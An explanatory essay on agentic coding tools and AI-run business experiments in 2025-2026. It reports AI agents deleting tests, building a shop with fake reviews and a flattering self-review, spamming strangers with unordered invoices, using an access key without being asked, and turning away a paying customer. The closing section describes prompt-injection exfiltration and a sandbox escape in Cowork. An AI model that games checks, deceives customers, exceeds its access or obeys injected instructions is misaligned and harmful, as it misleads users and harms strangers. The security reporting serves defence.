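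The main agent now gives the first task, and little else, to a subagent. When that subagent finishes, a second one checks whether it built everything in the plan and nothing extra. If there is a problem, the first subagent fixes it and a new reviewer, with no knowledge of the earlier attempt, checks again. Another reviewer then checks the quality of the code, with the same cycle of fixes and new reviewers, before the main agent moves on to the next task. Vincent had split the review in two that December, in *Superpowers 4* (2025). With a good specification, his agents often ran for six to eight hours without him.

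The $20 figure comes from the earlier experiment, which had no subagents or reviewers, so it isn't the price of a to-do list made with Superpowers. Vincent said planning was a huge part of the cost. Since the plan already contained most of the code, the subagents that followed it could often run on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model. He hadn't tried very hard to save money, because he thought broken software was more expensive.

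Much of the work went into getting the model to follow the skills. Vincent tested other instances of Claude under pressure, collected the reasons they gave for skipping a step, and rewrote the skill to rule those reasons out. He also found that if a skill's short description explained what it did, the model often relied on that and didn't open the skill. His descriptions therefore state only when to use the skill, although Anthropic advises also stating what it does.

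Around November, Claude began deleting Vincent's tests. He stopped it as it was about to delete all of them, opened five new sessions, and asked each why it might behave that way. Four answered, in similar terms, that his instructions made Claude responsible for every test and described a single failing test as the failure of the whole project, and that a deleted test can't fail. He added a line stating that the only thing worse than a failing test was a reduction in test coverage, and the deletions never recurred. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this one led to a fix that worked. The episode is also a warning about long instruction files, since his rules had probably caused the problem.

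### Gas Town

Steve Yegge, who had been programming for 40 years and was well known for his long blog posts, launched Gas Town at the start of January. It was the most ambitious of these systems and by far the hardest to understand, partly because he named its components after mayors, polecats and convoys. Klabnik, who hadn't used it, explained it more plainly in *How to think about Gas Town*. A user has some projects, each project has a list of bugs and requested features, and Gas Town sends agents to work through the list.

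The list is an earlier project of Yegge's called Beads. Agents usually kept their to-do lists in text files, which went out of date and had to be read from the beginning each time. Beads stores tasks as linked records that an agent can look up as in a database. It keeps the records with the project's code, so they remain after a session ends. Yegge had noticed that agents often found a fault but carried on without recording it because they treated it as unrelated to their job. With Beads, an agent could add the fault to the list for another agent.

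A user who wants a login system, for example, tells the Mayor, a Claude Code session with an overview of all the projects. According to the project's documentation, *Gas Town* (2026), the Mayor divides the request into tasks, bundles them into a "convoy" and assigns each one to a worker agent, or "polecat". Polecats each have their own copy of the project, so they can't overwrite each other's files, and their work survives a crash.

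When a polecat finishes, its session ends and its changes join a queue. Another agent, the Refinery, combines several sets of changes, tests them together, and merges them if they pass. If they fail, it keeps halving the batch until it finds the faulty set, then merges the others. With one faulty set among eight, this takes three more rounds of tests. Other agents watch for stuck workers, and those agents are themselves monitored by others.

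The agents communicate by a kind of email, an idea Yegge took from the developer Jeffrey Emanuel. He reasoned that models are good at whatever has been in their training data longest, and email has been around since the 1970s. It worked, with some confusion over which agent was which. He had named the polecats after Snow White's seven dwarfs, and once found a message in which the Mayor told Sneezy that Sneezy was not the Mayor and should read its own inbox.

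Yegge advised never watching the agents work. He looked only at those that had stopped, many of which hadn't really finished. He said on Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 1908* (2026) that he gave hard design problems to a crew of agents all at once, and that about eight in ten got done and the other two got lost. Sometimes he could find the missing design, and sometimes he had to start again. He compared himself to a factory manager with a new team, and took naps throughout the day because the work was so exhausting.

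He also called the Beads code "garbage right now" because he was a month behind on the constant reviews this kind of code needs, though it passed its tests and people were using it. Gas Town could not have launched without Opus 4.5, the only model strong enough to run it reliably, and even with that model it broke a lot.

Critics of Gas Town mostly objected to its extravagance. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* complained that an agent has to spend tokens on every decision in the system, where ordinary software would follow a rule. *Gas town*, another blog post, joked that asking it for a website would set a data center on fire. Klabnik called Gas Town "aggressively not rigorous", but was glad somebody was trying it and compared it to the rockets that exploded in the early days of spaceflight.

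### Compaction and permission prompts

Users of all kinds complained about compaction. A developer at Geocodio (2026) called the problem "Claude amnesia". Claude would be building what they had agreed on, then forget the database design or quietly remove tests it couldn't fix. *Claude Code #4*, a February post by Mowshowitz, quotes another user who is often close to solving a bug when Claude compacts the session and "wakes up lobotomized". That user wanted to pay Anthropic for a longer context window instead.

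Some users turned automatic compaction off and started a new session when they reached the context limit. Yegge regarded compaction as a failure. Before an agent's window filled up, he gave it a saved instruction, "land the plane", which made it go through a checklist of loose ends such as unsaved work and open tasks. Mowshowitz thought users should try never to get near the limit, because a full window costs more and makes the model perform worse. Huntley and Vincent both avoided long sessions by giving each piece of work a fresh window.

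Users agreed less about permission prompts. Cherny approved common commands that he knew were safe and let Claude ask about the rest. He let it work without asking only on very long jobs, in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little harm. Petr Baudis suggested the reverse, allowing every command except those containing `rm`, `git` or `curl`, which delete files, manage the project's history and exchange data with the internet. Mowshowitz agreed that most of the really bad accidents involve those three, but expected approving every use of `git` to get tiresome very quickly. He also noted that the rule works only if the agent isn't trying to get around it. An agent could, for example, delete a file with a short Python script instead of `rm`.

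Huntley had gone furthest, giving his agents full administrator rights over a dedicated machine. They published their changes in under 30 seconds, and he didn't review the code. To anyone worried that an agent might delete a database, he replied that an engineer should make this impossible, for instance by never giving the agent a password that lets it change the data. This is good advice for dangerous actions that someone can foresee, but it doesn't help much with unforeseen ones or with an attacker who has hidden instructions in something the agent reads.

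Yegge came to a similar conclusion when his agents kept opening pull requests. He had repeatedly told them not to, since he maintained the project himself. A hook that blocked the command solved the problem immediately.

### Whether the setups paid off

One sceptic asked in January whether any of the people spending thousands of dollars on Claude Code had shipped anything of note. Emanuel replied that he had shipped a great deal in eight weeks and that many thousands of people used it. Another user thought 90% of the posts he saw were about building systems for their own sake. The writer Jasmine Sun argued that people got 90% of the benefit with no special setup and that the guides were scaring off beginners. Neither percentage was meant literally, but Peter Steinberger, one of the most productive users, also kept his setup simple.

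Karpathy, who was doing about 80% of his programming through agents, thought the enthusiasm for agent swarms was "too much for right now". The models still made wrong assumptions and acted on them without checking, and adding more agents doesn't obviously fix this. A reviewer with a fresh context window, as in Superpowers, may catch a wrong assumption if it contradicts the plan, but not if the plan contains it.

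Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team had a more basic objection. According to Dev Interrupted's *Scaffolding is coping not scaling, and other lessons from Codex*, he thought anyone who relies on complex scaffolding (the structure built around a model to guide it) is coping with the model's weaknesses. His team was removing as much of its own harness as it could. The argument draws on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on hand-coded human expertise. On this view, each new model makes some scaffolding useless, and whatever remains gets in the way.

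Sottiaux's employer sells the model, so he has a reason to credit it. The same issue of the newsletter praised the payments company Block for writing rule files and background documents for every project, which its engineers extended whenever an agent went wrong. Mowshowitz suspected that both sides were right on different timescales. A fixed structure is useful for a specific job this week, but its owner will probably have to redo it eventually.

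Direct comparisons were rare. One user had Gas Town build a simple to-do app. It took effectively one prompt, and he hardly intervened except to get past Gas Town's bugs. He thought Opus with Beads alone would have taken about as long and used far fewer tokens, but would have needed several prompts and corrections. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who values their attention more than the tokens. A to-do app is too small to show whether twenty agents can build something beyond the reach of one.

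The firmer numbers don't directly measure the effect of users' own additions. The jump in Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score came from replacing one complete harness with another, and users who add skills to Claude Code already have the better harness. The study of open-source projects with instruction files is more relevant, but it can't show that the files caused the smaller decline in quality.

Vincent's later releases provide some indirect evidence. In June 2026 his company, Prime Radiant, announced that version 6 of Superpowers produced results of the same quality while being up to 50% faster and up to 60% cheaper. If so, more than half of what users of the previous version spent on some jobs did not improve the result. These figures come from the company itself and describe the best cases. Still, people who build an elaborate process rarely find that so much of it was unnecessary.

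Pike pointed out in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that OpenAI staff could start an agent on a vague idea and throw the result away at almost no cost, because they don't pay for tokens. Everyone else pays for theirs, and wasteful work is easy to miss when it runs on a distant server. In May, Willison (2026) quoted a satire in which an ambitious employee asks the chief executive for $18,000 of credits to demonstrate "Ralph Loops", does nothing with them, and gets promoted.

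### What became of them by late 2026

Anthropic soon built versions of several of these ideas into Claude Code. It released official skills within weeks of Superpowers and the Ralph plugin in December. In January it replaced Claude Code's temporary to-do lists with tasks that are stored in files, can depend on one another, and can be shared by several sessions. Yegge said the company had credited Beads as an inspiration. In early February Anthropic announced agent swarms alongside Opus 4.6.

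In the same interview, Yegge predicted that orchestrators would run smoothly after one or two more versions of Opus, perhaps by summer. In April he announced Gas City, a kit for building your own orchestrators, and by May he had moved all his work to it (Yegge, 2026, *Welcome to Gas City*). That month the company Kilo launched a hosted version of Gas Town. Yegge told a reporter that he had expected the design to become simpler as the models advanced, "but that didn't happen" (quoted in Yegge, *Steve's Press*).

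In August Yegge gave a blunter account, which Willison excerpted. He said Gas Town had worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, which kept finding "just two more things" to adjust in Gas Town and never got to the real work. He mentioned other problems but called this the final straw. He also admitted that he had meant Gas Town to be reusable but had only ever used it to build itself. This largely answers the sceptics' question in his case. It also complicates his explanation, because adjusting Gas Town was the real work if he had no other project.

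Huntley had already described how instructions can become outdated. The elaborate prompts he wrote for Sonnet 3.5 no longer applied to later models. Instructions in capital letters worked well with Anthropic's models but made GPT-5 overly cautious, so a user who switched models might blame the new one for a problem caused by the old instructions. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the harness, for Opus 5. Anyone whose setup had worked well with Opus 4.5 therefore had good reason to retest it with each new model and perhaps delete most of it.

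Beads, the simpler part of Yegge's work, proved more popular. In August, Gas Town's GitHub page showed 26,600 stars for Beads, 17,800 for Gas Town and 1,200 for Gas City.

Superpowers was the most popular of these projects. It reached the top of GitHub's list of trending projects on 14 January and had 330,700 stars by 3 December, according to Star History's *obra/superpowers*. Anthropic's *Superpowers* page showed just over a million installs in May. Neither figure measures how many people still use it, but lecturers at UT Austin were teaching its workflow by the time it reached version 6.3.

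Skills spread beyond Claude Code. OpenAI was adding them to Codex by December 2025, and Jesse Vincent rewrote many of his so that they no longer assumed a particular model or harness. The project's *Superpowers* page now includes instructions for rival agents such as OpenCode and Pi. A skill is mostly a text file, so it is easy to move to another agent and to shorten when a better model arrives, and Vincent has kept shortening his. Version 7.0.2, released on 3 November, asks the user fewer questions before it starts and begins by asking why they want the thing built, according to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026).

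## Ethan Mollick's attempt to have Claude Code build a business

Ethan Mollick, the business-school professor who writes One Useful Thing, gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, one request and left it alone. He asked it to come up with an idea for an online or software business that would make him $1,000 a month, and to carry it out. He specified that he shouldn't need to know how to code or do "anything at all except run some program you give me once". He published the results on 7 January 2026.

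### The website

Claude Code asked Mollick three multiple-choice questions and decided to sell sets of 500 prompts (ready-made instructions for an AI model) to professionals for $39. It then worked for an hour and 14 minutes without further input, writing hundreds of files of code and prompts. At the end it gave him a single file to run, which put a working website online, including a working payment link.

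A set of prompts suited the request because a download needs no stock, staff or delivery, and Claude could write the whole product itself. Mollick didn't say how good the prompts were. One reader asked, pointing out that many bad prompt collections already existed.

The site was full of what Mollick called "very sketchy fake marketing claims" and had fake reviews for a shop that had no customers yet. Mollick had asked for an income and for everything to work well without specifying that the advertising should be true, but most people wouldn't think they needed to say so.

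He then asked Claude to test the live site as several kinds of user. Claude took control of his browser, scrolled through the pages and wrote a fairly optimistic report. Mollick knew that models tend to flatter people, so he asked for a more critical one. In the second report, Claude was better at finding problems and pointed out the fake reviews. It could evidently recognise the deception in its own work, but did so only after Mollick asked it to be more critical. He thought he could easily have Claude carry out the report's suggestions, but described this only as a possible next step.

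The experiment is good evidence that Claude Code could build and launch a simple website from a short request, since Mollick's readers could visit the site. The experiment ended before testing the business itself.

### Twenty-six sales a month

Mollick removed the payment link from the public version, so nobody bought anything. He strongly suspected that he would have made the $1,000 if he had ignored his conscience and sold the prompts. But the site had invented reviews, and an honest version might well have sold less.

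At $39 a set, 26 sales bring in $1,014. A typical card fee of about 3% plus 30 cents would raise the required sales to 27, before any spending on advertising. Few people would buy the same 500 prompts twice, so the business would need about 26 new customers every month, or 312 a year.

A new website has almost no visitors, and advertising is the obvious way to get some. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, turned 1.7% of the clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The 26 sales needed to bring in $1,000 at $39 each would take 650 visitors at 4%, or about 1,530 at 1.7%. At the lower rate, each sale would take about 59 clicks, so the adverts would cost more than the product's price if each click cost over 66 cents. Even at 50 cents a click, Mollick would keep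 less than $10 from each sale and need more than 100 sales a month to make $1,000. These conversion rates come from other products, so they are only a rough guide to his site.

Mollick didn't need adverts because he had a large newsletter audience. If 100,000 people saw a recommendation from him, about one buyer in 3,800 would be enough for the first month. Someone without an audience would have to pay for those visitors or find them some other way. In the comments on One Useful Thing, one reader doubted that the site would make $1,000 a month for anyone but Mollick, and another said they would be surprised if it made anything at all.

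Mollick replied that he didn't know. He wrote that lots of people made money from prompt packages and classes, and that $1,000 didn't take many sales, but it wasn't a sure thing. Claude had also proposed an elaborate marketing strategy, which he left out of the post but thought would have improved the odds. He said the specifics mattered less to him than the idea that the models were crossing a threshold of capability. This is a fair defence of the demonstration, but it gives up most of the claim about income.

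### Cheating customers and running out of them

In a brief comment, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, agreed that the site could earn the money, provided the owner didn't mind ripping people off. A target of $1,000 a month doesn't rule out misleading people, and an agent given no other instructions may treat that as acceptable.

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, thought the money wouldn't last even if Mollick was right about the technology. In *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*, he predicted that in the first month a few unscrupulous readers would each make $1,000 and boast about it online. In the second, millions of people would ask Claude Code for the same thing and get much the same ideas. There would be "infinite sellers and extremely finite buyers", and Mollick's prompt business would stop earning. By the fourth month, he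 expected Anthropic and Google to be selling agents that helped people sift through the junk.

Karpf hadn't tried Claude Code, but this does little to weaken his argument because he accepted Mollick's description of it. He argued that if a product costs almost nothing to make and nobody can stop others copying it, competition will remove the profit. A commenter on his post added that hiring a cheap programmer to build an exploitative website had always been fairly easy, but even that small amount of trouble had limited how many were built.

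Karpf feared a similar pattern in science. He cited the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had discussed research in which scientists who used AI published more papers and advanced faster, but work done with AI covered a narrower set of topics.

One of Mollick's readers applied the argument to the price of the prompts. The reader thought that people might pay $39 as long as most of them didn't know that Claude could write a prompt set in minutes. Once they knew, the price would fall to roughly that of a $20 monthly Claude subscription, or to nothing if the free version could do it. To keep its price, a product would need something that buyers couldn't easily make themselves. The reader suggested that Mollick could sell the seven prompts out of 100 that he had found useful, because customers would then be paying for his judgement.

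Another reader objected that this confused effort with value, and that customers care about results. That is true, and people do pay for things they could make themselves, but the prompt set had no obvious advantage in its results either. Even this reader expected the value of paying someone else to do a job to fall by about a factor of ten.

One reader suggested settling the matter by having Claude build a new site, without lies on the page or in the marketing. AI Village, a public experiment, could then track the site's earnings. Other groups were already running similar tests.

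### Shops with rent and passing customers

The best-known test began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month. Anthropic described the test in *Project Vend*, published in June 2025. It ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when running businesses. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

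The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic described in another *Project Vend* report (2025) three weeks before Mollick's post. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, so the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of trouble. In one case, both agents were ready to sign a contract that set the price of January onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids.

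Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, was much more positive by the following summer. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson didn't think humans could do much better with the machine. Petersson gave no financial accounts to support this, and in September his company began offering outsiders its platform for running businesses with agents. Still, the second phase had already shown a large improvement, and he admitted that agents did worse as a business became more complicated. The vending machine also had an advantage over Mollick's website, since its customers worked in the building and already knew it was there.

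Andon Labs' bigger shops had to attract strangers. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in spring 2026 with $100,000 and a Claude-based manager called Luna. Five months later it had $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes Axel Backlund of Andon Labs, who thought Luna could do each task a shop needs but might be missing "something more strategic".

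*On Running a Real Business*, Luna's account after 13 days, conceded that people come once for the novelty but will return only for quality. Karpf had given much the same reason for expecting that Mollick's income would not last.

A café in Stockholm had a similar year. Its manager, an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini, started in mid-April with $21,000. In the first few weeks the café made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the spending went on opening the café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context window. By November the café still wasn't making a profit. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the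 model cost as much to run as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

### Online businesses that models invented

A store and a café have to pay rent and wages, so they are harder to run at a profit than a website. Two later experiments were closer to Mollick's because the models chose their own business and could sell online.

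In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments, and told it to make as much money as it could. After 72 hours, the businesses had attracted 11 real visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one model paid itself. The models had spent about $360 of the money, and running them had cost about $2,800 more.

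Several of them annoyed a lot of people. xAI's Grok 4.5 invented a résumé-rewriting service, collected 373 addresses from a public thread where programmers look for work, and repeatedly emailed the job seekers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of public code. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver those by email. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales method. The researchers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Like Mollick's agent, these models had instructions to make money but no explicit rule against deceiving or pestering people.

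Andon Labs set such rules for its own test, which it published on 5 December as *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. They couldn't send unsolicited messages, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They also couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot, which would surely have ruled out Mollick's prompts.

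All 15 businesses lost money. The spending column below adds each model's revenue to its losses, and none of the figures include the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

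Astra came first by spending very little. According to Faisal, it asked for human help 21 times and turned away a Santa actor who wanted to pay and was available in time, because it took the 24-hour rule too literally. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, added that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

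Claude's results are more useful for judging Mollick's guess. Claude spent about $156 per sale and took in about $63. At the same cost per sale, 26 buyers for a $39 prompt set would have cost about $4,000. Some of Claude's spending was on startup costs, which a longer-lived business could spread over more sales. The test also lasted just over three days, during the Christmas shopping season, so it can't show what any of these businesses would earn in a normal month. Andon Labs concluded that the models couldn't yet run a profitable business on their own but were getting close.

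All 12 sales came through Google adverts, and most of Claude's revenue came from two specific services. It earned $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes and $316 from four reports that builders needed for energy permits. Those customers had a deadline and were probably already searching for help, so these services address the shortage of buyers that Karpf described better than 500 general prompts do. But Claude spent so much finding the two funeral customers that the funeral business lost $503, more than any of the other 14.

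## Claude Code for work other than programming, and the launch of Cowork

Mollick asked Claude Code to create a business, but many other people who tried it that winter wanted help with smaller tasks, such as replying to an email or opening an awkward file. They were not interested in the code it wrote to do them.

An agent that can write and run programs can do most of what people do on a computer. Spreadsheets, calendar entries and photos are stored in known formats, and somebody has usually published code that reads them. Many online services let programs fetch and change the information a person sees on the screen. If the agent lacks a tool, it can write one, even for a single use. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He thought it could help with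 almost any computer task if the user knew what they were doing.

### How Claude Code turned on a kitchen light

In late December Andrej Karpathy read that Claude had worked out how to control another user's oven. He decided to see whether Claude Code could get into his own Lutron home automation system.

Claude searched Karpathy's wifi network and found the Lutron controllers, which pass commands to the lights. It then looked for open ports (numbered channels on which a device accepts connections), connected, and identified the devices and the version of their built-in software. It found the manual online as a PDF and told Karpathy which button to press on the control panel. This paired the system with his computer and gave Claude the digital certificates it needed to prove it had permission. Claude could now list everything on the system, including lights, shades, temperature controls and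 motion sensors. It switched his kitchen lights on and off to check that the connection worked.

Karpathy had to press one button. He noted that the button protected the house, since an intruder would have to be both on his wifi and at the panel, but he was sure many other household devices had no such step. He began building his own control panel to replace Lutron's app.

When a service has no convenient API, Claude can work through the user's browser, where the user is already logged in. The developer Nader Dabit had it delete a day's promotional emails this way and copy competitors' prices into a file. If it met a login page or a CAPTCHA, it paused until he had dealt with it.

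### Email, scans and old articles

Peter Wildeford had Claude Code read his to-do list and calendars and plan his day. When somebody emailed to ask for a meeting, Claude Code checked when he was free and drafted the reply. Molly Cantillon ran eight instances in parallel, with separate folders for areas such as email, health and trades, and had them text her when they finished. When Mowshowitz needed someone's contact details, Claude found them in a stored insurance certificate, where he would never have found them himself.

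Olson also mentioned unnamed people who had used Claude Code to compile expense reports or recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. Photo recovery programs have existed for years, so the agent probably found a suitable one and ran it correctly, which is still useful to someone who doesn't know such programs exist.

Some people estimated how much time they saved on data analysis. Mowshowitz's March round-up, *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, describes a monthly analysis of economic data that took 15 minutes of work instead of four or five hours. It also reports that Karpathy had Claude write software for an experiment in lowering his resting heart rate. This took an hour, and he thought it would have taken ten hours two years earlier.

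*Using Claude AI to Create HTML Viewer for MRI Data*, by nkko, reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, gets the images from his annual MRI scan on a USB stick that requires commercial Windows software. He had Claude find the reports and images on the stick, convert them to ordinary formats and build a web page for exploring them. He thought the result looked "way better". Lütke had asked for a viewer, though Olson described the program as analysing the scan. One critic on Hacker News pointed out that free viewers were already widely available. Medical scans can also hold many more shades of grey than an ordinary picture file, so the conversion may lose detail that a doctor needs, though this hardly matters for a patient who just wants to look at the images.

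Casey Newton had wanted a searchable archive of his own writing for nearly five years. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* describes how Claude exported 818 editions of his newsletter into a folder of text files, sorted by date, and connected itself to the folder. He could then ask when he had last written about a company, or what critics had said about Meta's Oversight Board, and get an answer from his own articles. This took less than half an hour. Claude was much slower when it had to work in his browser, where it asked for permission at every step, and adding a blog to his website took half a day. He suggested that readers worried about his tie to Anthropic could use Codex or Antigravity instead.

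### Whether tidying files is work

The writer Nabeel Qureshi was glad that people were using Claude Code for work other than programming, but some of these uses reminded him of the enthusiasm for note-taking apps. He argued that organising folders or having a model go through old notes feels like doing something but doesn't produce anything valuable. He compared reading AI summaries of books to consuming all your food as smoothies. Ben Springwater had seen very few uses that did more than demonstrate what was possible, though he acknowledged that his life was fairly simple and that he might not be the right customer.

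Mowshowitz conceded that organising files might be a waste of time, but said it was at least a good excuse to get better with Claude Code. That is a reasonable defence for someone who will need the skill later. But he also admitted that he wasn't doing more with the tool mainly because he couldn't think of enough things he wanted it to do, which somewhat supports Springwater. Newton's archive is a better answer to Springwater, because Newton had wanted it for years and kept having questions to put to it.

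### Cowork

Anthropic had noticed the same uses. On 12 January it released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explained that developers had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding.

Cowork was a new tab in Claude's Mac app, next to the ones for chatting and coding. The user chose a folder and described a job, such as sorting downloads or turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude made a plan and worked through it, and the user could add more requests without waiting for it to finish. Claude could also use skills, connections to outside services, and the Chrome browser. When people asked how Cowork differed from Claude Code, Willison answered "not a lot", apart from a less intimidating interface and a safer default setup.

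Cherny's team built Cowork in about ten days, largely with Claude Code. Felix Rieseberg, one of the engineers, told Every's *Vibe Check* that the team had been prototyping the idea since before Christmas, and that the week and a half covered only the final sprint to release. The team also reused Claude Code's foundations. As with Jaana Dogan's orchestrator, much of the thinking was done beforehand, but ten days is still very fast for a large company's commercial product.

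The safer setup was a virtual machine, which Claude Code had not used. Willison noticed an unusual folder name in the first command Cowork ran, so he had Claude Code reverse-engineer the app. It found that Cowork downloaded and started a small Linux system inside the Mac, which was supposed to have access only to the folders the user had chosen. This setup makes sense for beginners, who can't easily judge whether a terminal command is safe to approve.

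At first, only subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use Cowork (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan four days later.

The first reviewers liked the idea of Cowork more than the product. Willison asked it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. It found 46 drafts from the past three months, ran 44 searches of his site to see which he had published, and recommended three. One of those had already appeared in his software's documentation, but he still called the response good.

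Dan Shipper of Every had Cowork categorise a month of his calendar, which it did accurately in about an hour. He also asked it how many readers had clicked a button in one of Every's guides, which he would normally have asked an engineer. Cowork opened the company's analytics page in his browser and found the answer, about 4,000. It then largely failed to copy-edit a Google Doc because it had trouble selecting the text. Every had access to Cowork for only a few hours before launch, and sells its own AI tools, including one that organises files.

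A newsletter article also called *Cowork* said that sessions didn't sync between devices, that Claude's memory feature didn't work in Cowork, and that experts might as well use Claude Code directly.

Anthropic soon filled some of the gaps. It extended Cowork to business plans on 23 January and released a Windows version on 10 February, months earlier than expected. It also added plugins, whose release preceded a fall in software companies' shares. In *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), Cherny said he used Cowork to message colleagues who hadn't updated a shared spreadsheet, and mentioned a researcher who had it search museum archives for baskets. He said Anthropic's focus was business customers. By July, Cowork had enough users that one security flaw exposed around 500,000 of them. None of these sources measured how much time Cowork saved.

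### Steinberger's lobster

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger built something much less cautious, a small program that passed WhatsApp messages from his phone to Claude Code and sent back the replies. The first version took about an hour. He dates the program to 25 November, the day after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. He named the assistant Clawd and gave it the character of a space lobster.

On a trip to Morocco he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, and it answered even though he had written no code for handling sound. When he asked how, it explained that it had received a file with no extension, inspected the contents and recognised an audio format. It converted the file and looked for a transcription program on his computer, but he hadn't installed one. It then found his access key for OpenAI's services, sent the recording there, and replied to the transcript.

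Steinberger was delighted by this resourcefulness. He gave the assistant access to his email, calendar, contacts, cameras and lights, and eventually let it control the temperature of his bed. It checked him in for a flight by finding his passport on Dropbox and working through the British Airways website. It also ran on a schedule, so it could remind him to go to the gym without him messaging it first.

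He chose Opus to run the assistant, though he had Codex write its code. He considered Anthropic's Sonnet worse than Opus at following rules, and warned that such models were probably a bad idea for an agent with full access to a computer. The software was free to download, but users had to pay for the model.

The public discovered the project, by then named Clawdbot, in late January. Federico Viticci, the founder of the Apple site MacStories, wrote an influential essay about using it with Opus 4.5 through the messaging app Telegram. *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (Cassinelli, 2026) excerpts the essay. Viticci's assistant controlled his speakers, lights and Gmail. He had used 180 million tokens, which would cost $900 at Opus 4.5's standard input price, though Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed. Gruber (2026) found Clawdbot undeniably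 impressive but observed that all the excitement came from people who already understood such things.

Anthropic's lawyers objected that the name was too close to Claude. Steinberger changed it to Moltbot, because lobsters molt, and a few days later to OpenClaw. *Introducing OpenClaw* (Steinberger, 2026) reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in one week. By early February the project had over 145,000 stars, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation, according to Willison.

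Reporters who tried it had different impressions. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the reporter forwarded some voice memos, and the agent installed transcription software and saved the text on his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called as he was finishing the article. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, Newton connected his email, calendar and notes in about ten minutes. He liked that it kept daily notes and could remember earlier conversations, which Claude Code mostly couldn't. He spent the week trying to get a personalised morning briefing from it, but uninstalled it because of the ways the briefing broke.

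### Hidden instructions

An assistant that reads email is an easy target for prompt injection, because anybody can send it an email. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A useful email assistant does all three. Similarly, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, said OpenClaw's usefulness depends on "punching holes through every boundary" that his profession had spent decades building.

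Steinberger had considered the danger and accepted it. He thought the worst outcome would be that his keys leaked and he lost some time and money. But his assistant could read his WhatsApp messages, so a leak would also expose his friends.

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned users about prompt injection, and its help page advised them to watch for "suspicious actions". Willison thought it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and he was surely right, since an attack may look like any other step in a long job. Other defences didn't depend on the user. Claude summarised web pages before acting on them, partly to weaken any hidden instructions, and by default Cowork could contact only a short list of internet addresses.

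Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor found a way around the list. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explained that Anthropic's own service was on the list, so a hijacked Cowork could upload the user's files there to an attacker's account. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could also get out of its virtual machine on a Mac and reach other files, including keys for servers and cloud accounts. This flaw exposed around 500,000 users, according to *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (OECD, 2026), a short AI-generated summary. Anthropic has since addressed the flaw. Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and exposure doesn't mean that anyone stole the files.

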